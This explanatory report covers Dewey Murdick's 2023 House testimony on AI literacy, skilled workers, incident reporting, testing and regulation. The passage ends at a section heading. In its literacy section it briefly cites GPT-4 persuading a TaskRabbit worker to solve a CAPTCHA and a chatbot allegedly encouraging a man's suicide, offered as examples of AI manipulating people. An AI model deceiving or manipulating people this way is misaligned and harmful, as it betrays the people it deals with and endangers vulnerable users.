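# Dewey Murdick's June 2023 testimony on AI policy to the House Science Committee

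## The hearing, the witness and his three policy goals

On 22 June 2023 Dewey Murdick, then executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), testified on artificial intelligence before the US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. He was the last of five witnesses at a hearing titled "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest". He said that Americans must learn to work with AI systems, that the country needs more people with AI skills, and that the government should check whether its technology policies work as intended. His longer written statement added proposals on schooling, reporting AI failures, oversight of software and competition with China.

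### A committee gathering facts

OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than seven months before the hearing, and Congress had not decided what, if anything, to do about it. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the committee, said he expected this to be the first of several hearings on AI. Zoe Lofgren of California, its senior Democrat, hoped that Congress would soon move past fact-finding and decide what it could realistically do. Their opening statements, printed in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official record of the hearing, differ mostly in emphasis. Lucas wanted safeguards "without overregulation", while Lofgren thought regulation might be necessary but worried that it could harm innovation.

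The committee had already produced the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set a national strategy for investment in AI research, skills and technical standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurements and mostly voluntary technical standards, was responsible for part of the work under the act. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations on identifying and managing the risks of AI systems. Lofgren singled out the framework as a notable result of the act.

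Before the hearing, the House Science Committee circulated a background paper, the *Hearing Charter* (2023), which listed six questions. How can Congress shape AI to benefit the public most? Which gaps in private research on trustworthy AI should the government fill? What are the opportunities and risks of open-source systems? How should Congress invest in science and technology education? How will AI change the demand for skilled workers, and how can Congress prepare them? What would happen if the United States fell behind China in AI research or commercial use?

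Two of the committee's six questions concern skills and one concerns China, so much of Murdick's testimony answered a question the committee had asked. The committee did not ask directly which agency should regulate AI or how the government would find out whether a policy had worked, but Murdick raised both issues.

The charter also shows what worried the committee's staff that month. They cited estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000 and training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which left advanced research to a handful of rich companies. They put private AI investment in 2022 at $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China, but noted that nine of the top ten institutions by number of AI papers were Chinese universities. Their account of China relied partly on CSET's own research, including a report on American investment in Chinese AI companies.

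### The panel and its ties

The witnesses spoke in this order:

- Jason Matheny, president and chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, asked for risk assessments before developers train very large models and for safety tests before they release them.
- Shahin Farshchi, a general partner at the venture capital firm Lux Capital, wanted Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give researchers shared computing power and data. He feared that Google, Amazon and Microsoft would otherwise entrench their dominance.
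- Clément Delangue, co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, argued for open science and open-source software.
- Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard University and a former director of machine learning accountability at Twitter, asked for outside researchers to get access to companies' models, and for legal protection when they look for flaws.
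- Murdick came last.

Several of them used the term red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. Chowdhury defined it more narrowly for the members, as AI companies giving invited outside experts special access to look for flaws. Companies usually did this privately and chose what to publish. She was helping to design a public version, supported by the White House, in which thousands of people would compete to show how models could produce harmful content.

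Two pairs of witnesses had ties to each other. Lucas told the members that Lux Capital had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, and Farshchi named the company among Lux's investments. The other pair was Murdick and Matheny. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), filed with Congress for the hearing, shows that Matheny was CSET's founding director, but Lucas did not mention this when he introduced him. Murdick had joined CSET's founding team under Matheny, and both had earlier worked at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

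Murdick and Matheny share a connection to CSET but made different proposals. Matheny asked the government to make companies report very large computing clusters and training runs, such as those above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and to have cloud providers check the identity of customers who train large models. Murdick proposed neither. Where the two men agree, for instance on the value of red teaming, their opinions are not independent because of the CSET connection.

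### Murdick, CSET and its money

Murdick holds a doctorate in engineering physics and has spent much of his career measuring research. According to his CSET profile, he was chief analytics officer and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, where he helped oversee the research portfolio. At IARPA he co-founded an office for "anticipatory intelligence", the forecasting of events and technologies, and he later directed science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation. He joined CSET as its first director of data science. This background may explain why one of his three main points was about whether the government measures the effects of its actions.

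He led the centre for nearly five years. Helen Toner, another member of the founding team, succeeded him as interim executive director on 2 September 2025 (CSET, 2025), and Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* profile now lists her as executive director. Murdick stayed at Georgetown as a professor of the practice. According to the university's *Dewey Murdick* profile, he works on how students can use AI without losing the habit of critical thinking. That is close to the first thing he urged on the committee.

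CSET, a policy research organisation in Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, studies how new technologies, especially AI, affect national and international security. It began in early 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, gave two reasons for caution that bear on Murdick's testimony. The funder feared that security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents, and that a new think tank might draw regulators to AI too early. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. After he left and Murdick became director, it added $42 million to its grant in 2021. This brought CSET's total funding for 2019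 to 2025 above $100 million, by CSET's own account. The Hewlett Foundation and others also contributed.

That dependence on one donor drew criticism in October 2023, when Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described how Open Philanthropy's money reached think tanks, federal agencies and congressional offices. Bordelon wrote that CSET was "funded almost entirely" by Open Philanthropy, and that the House Science Committee itself had a fellow from a programme Open Philanthropy paid for. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told him that the network's interest in speculative catastrophes would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also expected the network to push for licences that only the leading companies could easily obtain. Two of those companies,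 OpenAI and Anthropic, had financial and personal links to Open Philanthropy.

CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, replied that the centre kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations and that some of its researchers stressed present-day harms. The committee's spokesperson said policy staff directed its fellow's work.

The argument has gone on since. Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies in 2024 that fellows paid from outside were shaping AI policy for their funders' benefit. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) added records of how Matheny, once in the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper itself conceded that such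 ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views. (Open Philanthropy has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025.)

Murdick's testimony fits the critics' description poorly. His examples were drivers who follow a GPS into a lake, chatbots that make things up and algorithms that courts use in sentencing, and he did not warn of human extinction. On licensing, he asked how to keep large companies from capturing the regulator, a worry much like Raji's. But a funder can have influence without dictating what people say, by choosing which people and subjects get ten years of steady work, and one witness's statement is no evidence against that kind of influence.

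### Three goals that get in each other's way

Murdick told the committee that he heard American leaders "implicitly" voicing three goals when they talked about technology and security. He gave each a short label in his written statement, *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023). "Run faster" means driving innovation at home. "Tech protect" means impeding adversaries' progress in crucial areas. "Consumer safety" covers the safe and secure use of AI in ways that reflect a society's values.

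The three goals come from CSET's *The Policy Playbook* (2023), a brief that Murdick published the same month with his colleagues Jack Corrigan and Melissa Flagg. *The Policy Playbook* describes ways to pursue each goal and their drawbacks. Governments can drive innovation by paying for research, training workers or admitting skilled immigrants, but subsidies can entrench powerful firms, and lighter rules can leave flaws in place. They can impede adversaries by denying them technology or guarding against espionage, but these measures tend to weaken over time or when allies do not join in. To make technology safer to use, governments can require a feature (cars must have airbags), set a performance standard (cars must reach a certain fuel efficiency) or make companies run an internal process for managing risk. *The Policy Playbook* notes that most "responsible AI" frameworks take this last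 approach and give few specifics on what success would look like.

They use "policy lever" to mean a broad kind of power that a government can use to bring about change. Funding, for example, is a lever that covers instruments such as grants, loans and subsidies. They counted 15 levers but did not present the list as complete. Nine act directly, including immigration policy, procurement and regulation. The other six make the direct ones work better, such as international coalitions or research that helps officials see what effect a measure has had.

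Their clearest example of goals in conflict is the "internet of things", the household and office devices that connect to the internet. Governments let manufacturers fill homes and workplaces with these devices while requiring little security. This helped innovation but hurt safety, because many of the devices failed to meet even basic standards, and attackers used compromised ones in incidents such as the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked machines. By 2022, the United States and other countries were trying, decades late, to repair the damage with safety labels.

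Two of the witnesses, Chowdhury and Matheny, did not accept that safety and innovation conflict. Chowdhury told the members that "brakes help you drive faster", and Matheny argued that government safety standards had won early American aircraft and medicines the trust of consumers and, with it, the market. Corrigan, Flagg and Murdick had written that safety regulation is "often" at odds with innovation, which leaves room for cases like Matheny's. The disagreement is about whether AI is such a case, and that depends on whether buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one and will pay more for it. Buyers of cheap connected devices mostly could not tell which ones were safe.

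Murdick's testimony also leaned further towards oversight than the brief did. In the brief, the three authors found it sensible for American leaders to favour innovation over safety rules, since most of the leading AI companies were American. Murdick told the committee that fear of China should not deter the United States from oversight.

The scheme helps an official notice that a measure serving one goal will set back another, but it doesn't establish how much innovation a given gain in safety is worth. Murdick's answer was to watch the effects closely and adjust. That improves the information available, but someone still has to decide how to weigh the goals against each other.

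### Three points, written and spoken

Murdick organized his testimony around three recommendations. First, people must get used to working with AI and, above all, learn when to trust a system and when to question or ignore it. Second, the country needs specialists who can build AI systems and a general public that understands them well enough to use and debate them. Third, the government should monitor every policy it enacts, such as export controls on chips, to see whether it works or needs changing. He treated testing AI systems for flaws as a separate task, under oversight.

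The written statement is seven pages long, and Murdick could deliver only part of it in five minutes. In his spoken testimony, he kept the three points, the outline of his view of China and a quick list of oversight ideas. He left out nearly all the detail on education, including the statement's only mention of NIST, as a body that could draw up a framework of AI jobs and skills. He also left out his call to rethink who is liable when software fails, and a page of questions for Congress to answer before it creates a new agency.

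Murdick shortened his third point the most when he spoke. In his written testimony, he explained how the three goals conflict, asked whether anyone knew if chip controls had slowed the adversary in question, and said the government had no comprehensive capability to find out. When he returned to the subject at the end of his oral statement, he said he was "going too long" and gave it two sentences.

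## AI literacy, skilled workers and a NIST framework of AI jobs

In his second point, Murdick called for AI literacy among the general public and for more specialists. These goals need separate policies, because training thousands more engineers would not necessarily make voters better informed.

### When to trust the machine

Murdick's case for AI literacy starts from human-machine teaming, in which people work alongside AI systems and learn when to rely on them. He described three ways this can go wrong. People may trust a system when they shouldn't, like the drivers who follow a GPS into a lake. They may distrust it when it is right and miss large productivity gains. Or the system may manipulate them. He saw possible early hints of this in GPT-4 persuading a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites, and in a chatbot named Eliza allegedly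 encouraging a Belgian man's suicide.

Murdick's remedy was balanced trust, meaning that people should rely on a system only as far as it is reliable at the task. If a program reads 100 medical scans and gets 90 right, a doctor who accepts every reading makes ten mistakes, and one who ignores the program gains nothing from it. A doctor who has learned which kinds of scan the program misreads can accept most of its results and check the rest.

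Murdick thought people could learn when to trust an AI system the way soldiers and firefighters learn to trust each other, by training together until each knows what the others will do. Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat and a doctor, asked how patients and doctors could have confidence in medical AI when programs that read mammograms were causing unnecessary tests. Murdick recalled working with the armed forces early in his career and suggested that doctors spend hours practising with AI systems as part of their training. Matheny answered that each program should be tested against current medical practice. Murdick's idea depends on Matheny's, because doctors can't learn when to trust a program if nobody has measured where it fails.

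The military comparison is imperfect because soldiers can train with the same colleagues for months, whereas a company can change its chatbot overnight and leave users with habits that suited the old version. Murdick also cited no evidence that this sort of training makes civilians better judges of AI output. Training probably helps least against manipulation. The TaskRabbit worker did not know he was dealing with a machine, so lessons about the weaknesses of chatbots would have been little use to him.

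Murdick cared even more about democracy than about productivity. He told the members that people can't debate AI meaningfully unless they understand enough about it. When Jamaal Bowman, a New York Democrat, asked how AI might worsen the country's social problems, Murdick turned to disinformation and again recommended AI literacy. But in the same answer he admitted that fake text is very hard to detect, and he mentioned teachers who had punished students because of a detection tool that didn't work. AI literacy can help modestly by teaching people that detectors are unreliable and that a recording no longer proves much, but it can't teach them to spot fakes that experts can't spot.

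Murdick did not say how much understanding of AI is enough. Voters choose between energy policies without knowing how a reactor works. For many decisions about AI, knowing who suffers from a system's errors may be more useful to them than knowing how it produces its answers.

### Schools, colleges and certificates

Murdick asked Congress to work with the states on K-12 AI education and to fund nonprofits that write curricula and class materials. No other item on his list mentions general literacy. He called for "widespread training" but made no specific literacy proposal for adults, who were already using chatbots at work and would not go back to school.

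He hoped that K-12 teaching would also lead some pupils to specialise. But in CSET's *Views of AI PhD Recipients on Resources*, 77% of people with AI doctorates from American universities ranked a strong university and research system first or second among five resources for the supply of home-grown specialists. School and college teaching in science and technology most often came fourth. These respondents may be poor judges of American schools, though, since many people who earn these doctorates come from abroad.

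Most of his other proposals involved community colleges, which offer two-year degrees and shorter courses. He wanted more "stackable credentials" (short qualifications that students can combine) and easier transfers to four-year universities. He proposed federal grants or tax credits to encourage companies and colleges to work together, and a White House office to support AI education in community and technical colleges. He also wanted Congress to reform and expand existing programmes that do not lead to a degree.

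Max Miller, an Ohio Republican, asked what community colleges could do in the short term. Farshchi, who had attended one in California, said they prepared students to transfer to a university or enter an existing trade. He thought they could also retrain workers for jobs that AI was about to create. Murdick gave the example of an English graduate who wants to work in data science and earns certificates one at a time. He had spent 12 years in education after high school and didn't think that was for everyone.

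To make AI certifications worth having, Murdick proposed that federal agencies give job applicants credit for them, and companies might follow. That could go wrong if agencies reward a certificate before anyone has agreed on what its holder should be able to do. His proposal for NIST, the last item on the list, addresses that problem.

### A catalogue of AI jobs

Murdick suggested that Congress commission "entities like NIST" to write and regularly update a framework of technical and nontechnical AI roles. His model was the NICE framework, NIST's catalogue of cybersecurity work. It uses short statements to describe tasks and the knowledge and skills they require, and groups the tasks one person might be responsible for into a work role. Employers, colleges and examiners can then use the same terms to write job advertisements, plan courses and set tests.

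An AI framework might, for example, include the role of testing hiring software. One task would be to check whether a program rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than those from another. The tester would need some knowledge of statistics and employment law, and the skill to design a fair test and explain its results to a manager.

Such a role mixes technical and nontechnical work, and Murdick wanted the framework to cover both. NSPC Batten (2026) noted that discussions of AI talent often neglect nontechnical workers such as philosophers and policy experts, and called for better figures on who hires them. Standard job descriptions would make those figures easier to collect.

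NIST would first have to decide who counts as an AI worker. When Miller asked Murdick to describe the workforce, he began with a landscaper who had trouble writing and used a language model to prepare proposals for customers. He went on to engineers, product managers and marketing staff, and concluded that "all of us" would be part of this economy in some way. His answer is a good argument for teaching everyone about AI, but it doesn't help define a workforce. If the landscaper is an AI worker, it is hard to say how many AI workers the country lacks. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) concentrated on highly skilled people, such as those who develop algorithms, train models, design hardware and run data centres.

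A framework also doesn't train workers by itself. It makes courses and certificates easier to compare, but someone still has to pay for the teaching, and NIST would have to revise its descriptions often enough to keep up with jobs that change quickly.

### Keeping foreign graduates

Schooling takes years, so Murdick wrote that Congress could help "right away" with a targeted immigration programme for highly skilled people. At the hearing, Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, cited CSET's finding that two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes are international, and said that immigration law kept them from staying. Murdick blamed bureaucracy for many of the obstacles. He admired Canada, which by his account lets a skilled worker's whole family start work on the same day as the worker. In the United States, the spouse of someone on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers,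 can usually get a work permit only when the family is far along in the process of getting permanent residence.

Ross's figure came from *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, a 2019 CSET study. Remco Zwetsloot and his colleagues collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities and analysed 43,000 immigration records and several surveys. About 90% of the international PhD students took a job in the United States after graduating, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. The share who stayed was above 90% for Chinese students and about 75% for Europeans. Of those who left, less than a fifth went to China.

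The study therefore supports Murdick's complaint about bureaucracy better than Ross's claim that the law keeps graduates from staying. Most of those with doctorates stayed, and the researchers found no recent decline. But the immigration system made staying a slow and uncertain process. The researchers cited an estimate that an Indian with an AI doctorate would wait about 50 years for a green card, which grants permanent residence. Visa rules also made it harder to join or start a young company. Fewer than 20% of the international graduates who entered the private sector worked at small companies, compared with more than 40% of the Americans.

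The reassuring figures on retention cover only international PhD graduates, a small minority of the people Ross was talking about. American universities were producing about 44,000 international master's graduates a year in AI-related fields and 3,000 international PhDs, but no government survey tracked where the master's graduates went.

Advocates have continued to make Murdick's case. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) makes 11 recommendations for attracting and keeping foreign specialists, and notes that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI startups. ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand* (2025) calls for faster green cards, especially for graduates in computer science and engineering.

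Federal policy moved mostly in the other direction. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on employers for each new H-1B petition, initially for 12 months. The immigration service then exempted people already in the country who were changing their visa status, including many foreign students. The fee therefore spared many of the graduates whom Ross wanted to keep, but it made recruiting from abroad much more expensive. In December 2025 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that favours higher-paid jobs in the H-1B lottery, which disadvantages graduates on starting salaries.

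### People or computing power

Murdick wrote that the importance of people had been CSET's "top, most consistent finding" since 2019. Farshchi instead told the members that the cost of training the most advanced models was a steep barrier to newcomers, and warned of a concentration of resources like Standard Oil's. He said Google and Microsoft were investing in AI startups on condition that the startups spend the money on the investor's own computing services. He wanted NAIRR to help competitors of the big cloud companies offer computing power to startups, and perhaps to give some directly to startups and researchers. His firm, Lux Capital, invests in such startups and would benefit.

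The best evidence for Murdick's position is a survey that CSET ran in mid-2022. Micah Musser and four CSET colleagues published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource Is the Human*, and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues analysed them in more detail in *Resource Democratization* (2024). CSET compiled a list of 27,172 authors from leading AI journals and conferences and 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, and two-thirds of those who finished worked in academia.

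Ninety per cent of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to their most significant project. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of computing power, and 51% of unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people, while about a fifth would first buy computing power. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of computing power. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked computing power.

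These numbers have several weaknesses:

- The responses came from fewer than 2% of the people on the list, and those who answered may not be typical.
- Few researchers would deny that researchers' skill matters. The budget question is better evidence because it forced them to choose.
- Academics reported using about as many hours of computing as people in industry, but an hour on an old chip counted the same as an hour on a new one.
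- The survey took place months before ChatGPT appeared.

The survey covers a whole field, including robotics and computer vision, whereas Farshchi was worried about startups that want to compete with OpenAI. Gelles and colleagues accepted that a lack of computing power was holding back the largest models, but thought this affected only a small minority of researchers. In an opinion article for The Hill, Musser urged AI commentators to make policy proposals that suit the whole field, not just "a few important but anomalous language models".

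That advice has aged badly, because those language models became the centre of the industry. Part of CSET's wider argument has aged badly too. Its paper *AI and Compute* (2022) described how the computing demands of leading models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, a more than tenfold yearly increase that could not last. In May 2023, CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* claimed that growth in the largest models' needs was slowing. But the leading companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and few others can afford to train the most advanced models, so Farshchi was right about that part of the field.

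Murdick's own advice was less one-sided than CSET's slogan. He recommended investing in talent, algorithms, computing power and data together, and told Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, that the country needed "a balanced portfolio". Delangue added something that the survey had not compared. When Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked what smaller companies needed, he cited CSET's research and said that computing power was not enough without good data and access to AI systems. A university with skilled staff and its own machines still cannot examine a company's closed model without permission. (Hugging Face, which distributes open models, has an interest in this too.)

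The survey results give some support to a national computing resource like NAIRR, but more to grants. When asked which kinds of government help would be useful, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 chose computing power and 238 chose data. Gelles and colleagues found that the heaviest users of computing power worried most about getting enough of it. They warned that if more were offered to everyone, it might go mainly to researchers who already had plenty. NAIRR's effect on inequality therefore depends on how it allocates computing power.

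### The bills of June 2026

Three years after the hearing, the committee took up many of these ideas. On 25 June 2026, a date given in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), it approved a package of AI bills. The House Science Committee recorded these votes on the four that concern skills and research computing:

| Bill | Vote | What it would do | Closest idea at the 2023 hearing |
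|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT AI Act | 34–1 | Fund school materials and teacher training in AI literacy through the National Science Foundation (NSF) | Murdick's K-12 curricula |
| NSF AI Education Act | 33–0 | Expand NSF scholarships, fellowships and training for students, teachers and workers | Murdick's call for more AI training |
| Workforce for AI Trust Act | 35–0 | Fund interdisciplinary training and have NIST write a framework of AI tasks, knowledge and skills | Murdick's framework modelled on NICE |
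| CREATE AI Act | 29–0 | Establish NAIRR | Farshchi's request for NAIRR |

The NIST framework is the closest match to anything Murdick proposed, including its use of the NICE categories of tasks, knowledge and skills. The idea may not have come from him, because NICE was an obvious precedent for a committee that oversees NIST. Google, IBM and OpenAI also endorsed an earlier version of the bill, as the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9215, the Workforce for AI Trust Act* shows.

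The committee voted down an amendment to the NSF AI Education Act by Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, that would have allowed up to eight centres of AI excellence at community colleges or technical schools. Murdick had wanted a White House office for community and technical colleges, but the White House concentrated on younger students. In April 2025 Trump signed an order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, which set up a White House task force and a national student competition and promoted teacher training and apprenticeships.

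The latest step listed for the LIFT AI Act on the House Science Committee's page, *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026), is approval by the full committee. After that, a bill must still pass the full House and the Senate and get the president's signature. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House went home early in September until after the November elections. That left only a few working weeks before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill that has not become law will lapse.

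## Testing AI systems, reporting failures and deciding who regulates

Murdick sorted his proposals on oversight by how soon Congress could act on them. In the short term, he wanted the government to learn more about AI systems already in use and to improve the open-source resources that developers share. For the longer term, his written statement proposed more testing before release, new rules on who is responsible when software fails, and possibly a new agency. This order makes sense because officials who don't know where AI fails can't tell which systems need testing or which agency lacks the power to act.

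### Learning from failures

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of harms or failures involving AI. Murdick wanted some reporting to be voluntary and some required, but he didn't tell the committee who would report what to whom. A year later, he and his CSET colleague Owen Daniels supplied much of this detail in *Enabling Principles for AI Governance* (Daniels and Murdick, 2024). They suggested that agencies with a clear regulatory role and some distance from AI developers, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, oversee both mandatory and voluntary reports. Members of the public could complain to the government or to an outside organisation. The scheme would start with deaths, major property damage and harm to children. It would exclude military and intelligence systems, and sensitive cases could go through a separate, protected channel.

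Regulators could use the reports to see which failures recur across industries and to decide which systems need new tests after an update. Lawmakers could use them to settle who should be liable.

Reports alone don't show how often a system fails, though. Suppose one hospital reports ten tumours that its program missed and another reports two. The first program may be worse, or the hospital may have used it on ten times as many scans or checked its results more carefully. A regulator would also need to know how often each hospital used its program. Voluntary schemes also get most of their reports from careful organisations, which is a good argument for making some reports compulsory.

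Incident reports are also written after the harm has happened. Daniels and Murdick sorted harms into four groups: those that have already happened, probable ones from known risks, those that further study might uncover, and speculative ones such as human extinction. Incident reports are most useful for the first group. For the others, Daniels and Murdick wanted research into better tests and a government effort to watch for new AI capabilities.

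The second short-term step Murdick proposed was to examine the data and models behind high-consequence uses such as sentencing algorithms, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. An inspector could check which past cases a program learned from and what it predicts. If it predicts arrests rather than crimes, it may overestimate the risk that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods will reoffend. Judges could then give its scores less weight, and defence lawyers could challenge them. But Murdick admitted in his spoken testimony, printed in the House Science Committee's record, that the government did not know how to request models and training data for this purpose.

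Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, asked for developers to document their models and datasets in detail, partly to leave "a paper trail for review". Hugging Face already hosted more than 250,000 model cards, which are standard descriptions of AI models. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 35–0 for the READ AI Models Act, which would have NIST run a pilot programme to develop voluntary templates for such documents.

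Documentation would also help with the open-source resources that Murdick wanted to improve. Many companies build products on the same few pretrained models, so a flaw in one model can spread to all the products built on it. If the companies know which model they used, they can all benefit when it is repaired. Murdick did not say who should do this work or pay for it.

### Outside auditors and hackers

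Murdick asked the government to encourage third-party audits and red teaming, but gave the subject only a line. An auditor usually compares a system with a standard, for instance by checking whether a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. A red team looks for failures that nobody thought to include in a standard. Companies can use the results to fix their systems, and regulators and customers can use them too if the companies share them.

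Chowdhury gave the members an example from Twitter, where her team had invited the public to look for bias in an algorithm that cropped photos. Outsiders found two problems that her team, many of whom had doctorates, had not thought of. A single dot on a photo could change the crop, and the algorithm tended to cut out people in camouflage because they blended into the background.

Chowdhury (2023), in *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing*, described obstacles to more such work. New laws in the European Union and New York City required outside audits, but few people had the training to do them, and technology companies often hired those who did. She wanted access to models, public money for independent groups, and legal protection for "ethical hackers", who look for flaws without a company's invitation. The Justice Department had eased its policy on prosecuting them under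 the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But companies could still sue them, and state laws were often vaguer than the federal one.

After the death of Aaron Swartz, a programmer facing federal hacking charges, Lofgren introduced a bill to change the law so that it protected people who did similar work noncommercially. The bill made no progress against what she called "large vested interests". At the hearing she asked whether researchers could instead register with the government as noncommercial. Chowdhury thought that would be a great start, as long as someone checked that they stayed noncommercial.

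Red teaming caught on faster than legal protection for it. In December, Chowdhury (2023) told another House committee that few people outside cybersecurity had known the term "red teaming" in June. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October, used it fifteen times.

Some AI companies let outsiders test their models before release. METR, a nonprofit, has done this for Anthropic and OpenAI. This provides some of the access that Chowdhury wanted, but the companies choose which organisations get it and can stop inviting them, whereas a bank can't turn away a government examiner.

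### How much testing before release

Murdick complained that companies often release software without the thorough testing that food, drugs and financial products receive. He imagined a scale from current software practice to clinical trials. He wrote that the United States was "at one extreme end" but did not say how far it should move.

The right place on the scale probably depends on the product. A drug trial tests one fixed compound against a particular illness, and researchers decide beforehand what counts as success. A program that reads mammograms could go through a similar trial. A chatbot has no single purpose and its developer may change it every few weeks, so no trial could cover everything people do with it.

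Even a narrow use can be hard to test. Eric Sorensen, an Illinois Democrat, asked Farshchi how anyone could make driverless school buses safe. Farshchi proposed comparing the vehicles with human drivers. If human error causes an accident every 100,000 miles, the vehicle should be safe for at least that distance. Testers would need to cover several times that distance, though, because if accidents happen at random, a vehicle that has them twice as often as a human would still drive 100,000 miles without one about 14% of the time. Farshchi also thought engineers did not yet know all the ways in which these vehicles could fail.

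When Lucas asked whether the government should regulate particular uses of AI, Matheny defended his proposal to test very large models themselves, because people might not know in advance how the largest general-purpose models will be used. He was especially worried about models that a company publishes for anyone to download, because the company can't take them back.

Delangue took the opposite view, comparing AI to software in general, which has so many uses that governments regulate the risky ones, such as those in a particular industry, rather than all software. On this view, a bank's chatbot and a hospital's diagnostic program should face different rules even if both run on the same model.

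Each man was right about a different kind of risk. A developer can find out whether a model helps people write cyberweapons before anyone has built a product with it, and regulating only the model's use would catch that problem too late. But a developer can't tell from testing the model alone whether an employer's hiring program will be unfair, because that also depends on the employer's criteria and applicants.

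Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, disliked the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it gives software human qualities. He preferred properties that people can measure, such as robustness, and Matheny agreed that by "trustworthy" he meant systems that behave as predicted in a variety of environments. Daniels and Murdick described the science of measuring AI systems as being at an early stage. They wanted developers to test systems before release and again with every update, but warned that systems can still fail in conditions unlike the test. CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier*, which compares five proposals for governing the most advanced systems, found no consensus on which techniques best reduce the risks. A law that made companies pass a weak test could give their customers false confidence.

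### Who pays when software fails

Murdick also wanted to change the licence agreements that users accept when installing software, which often free the company from responsibility for any problem. If companies had to pay for the harm they caused, they would have a reason to test more, even without a regulator. Lawsuits could also reveal what a company knew about a flaw before releasing the product, and insurers could use that information to set prices.

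Changing licence agreements would mainly help customers, though. A defendant wrongly rated as dangerous by a court's algorithm never agreed to a licence and would need some other right to sue. It is also unclear who should pay when a volunteer publishes a model, a company adapts it and a hospital misuses the result. If the volunteer is liable for everything that follows, fewer people will publish models. If only the hospital is liable, the company has little reason to fix its product. Murdick did not suggest how to divide responsibility.

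Delangue recommended another kind of licence, the Open Responsible AI License, in which a developer limits what others may do with a model. These licences could help a developer act against misuse, but they put duties on the user, whereas Murdick wanted to put more duties on the company.

### Permission or notice

Licensing would require companies to get permission before building or releasing an AI system, while registration would only require them to tell the authorities. Lofgren preferred registration. She told the witnesses that Congress often didn't know enough to design a licensing system, that the technology was moving fast, and that even the creators of large models didn't fully understand them. Registration could still let outsiders audit the systems and help the government prevent harm.

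Her argument is strong where nobody knows what a safe system looks like, since an official can't sensibly grant or refuse permission without a standard. But registration alone doesn't stop a dangerous release. As a compromise, Chowdhury suggested requiring licences only for products with a large enough impact, measured for instance by number of users. She didn't want to stop students from experimenting for fun.

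Matheny's reporting rule is a form of registration for the largest projects. Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gave three example thresholds: computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The first two thresholds cover very different projects. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip, 1,000 chips would need 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or more than three years, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Many organisations would therefore have to report their chips long before they could train a model large enough to report. Three months later, his RAND colleague Jeff Alstott proposed a threshold of 10,000 chips at a Senate hearing where Murdick also testified (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Advanced Technology*,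 2023).

Thresholds like these are easy to check, but they measure size, which is only a rough guide to danger. A sentencing algorithm, the example that worried Murdick, can do serious harm with a tiny fraction of that computing power, so Matheny's rule would not cover it.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked whether federal contractors should have to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Matheny proposed going further and making cloud companies with federal contracts impose safety testing on all their customers. Universities that take federal research money already have to pass on rules protecting human subjects in a similar way. Matheny's proposal would require tests without a licensing agency. It would cover many AI developers that sell nothing to the government, but not a developer that owns its computers and has no federal contract.

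### A new agency, under conditions

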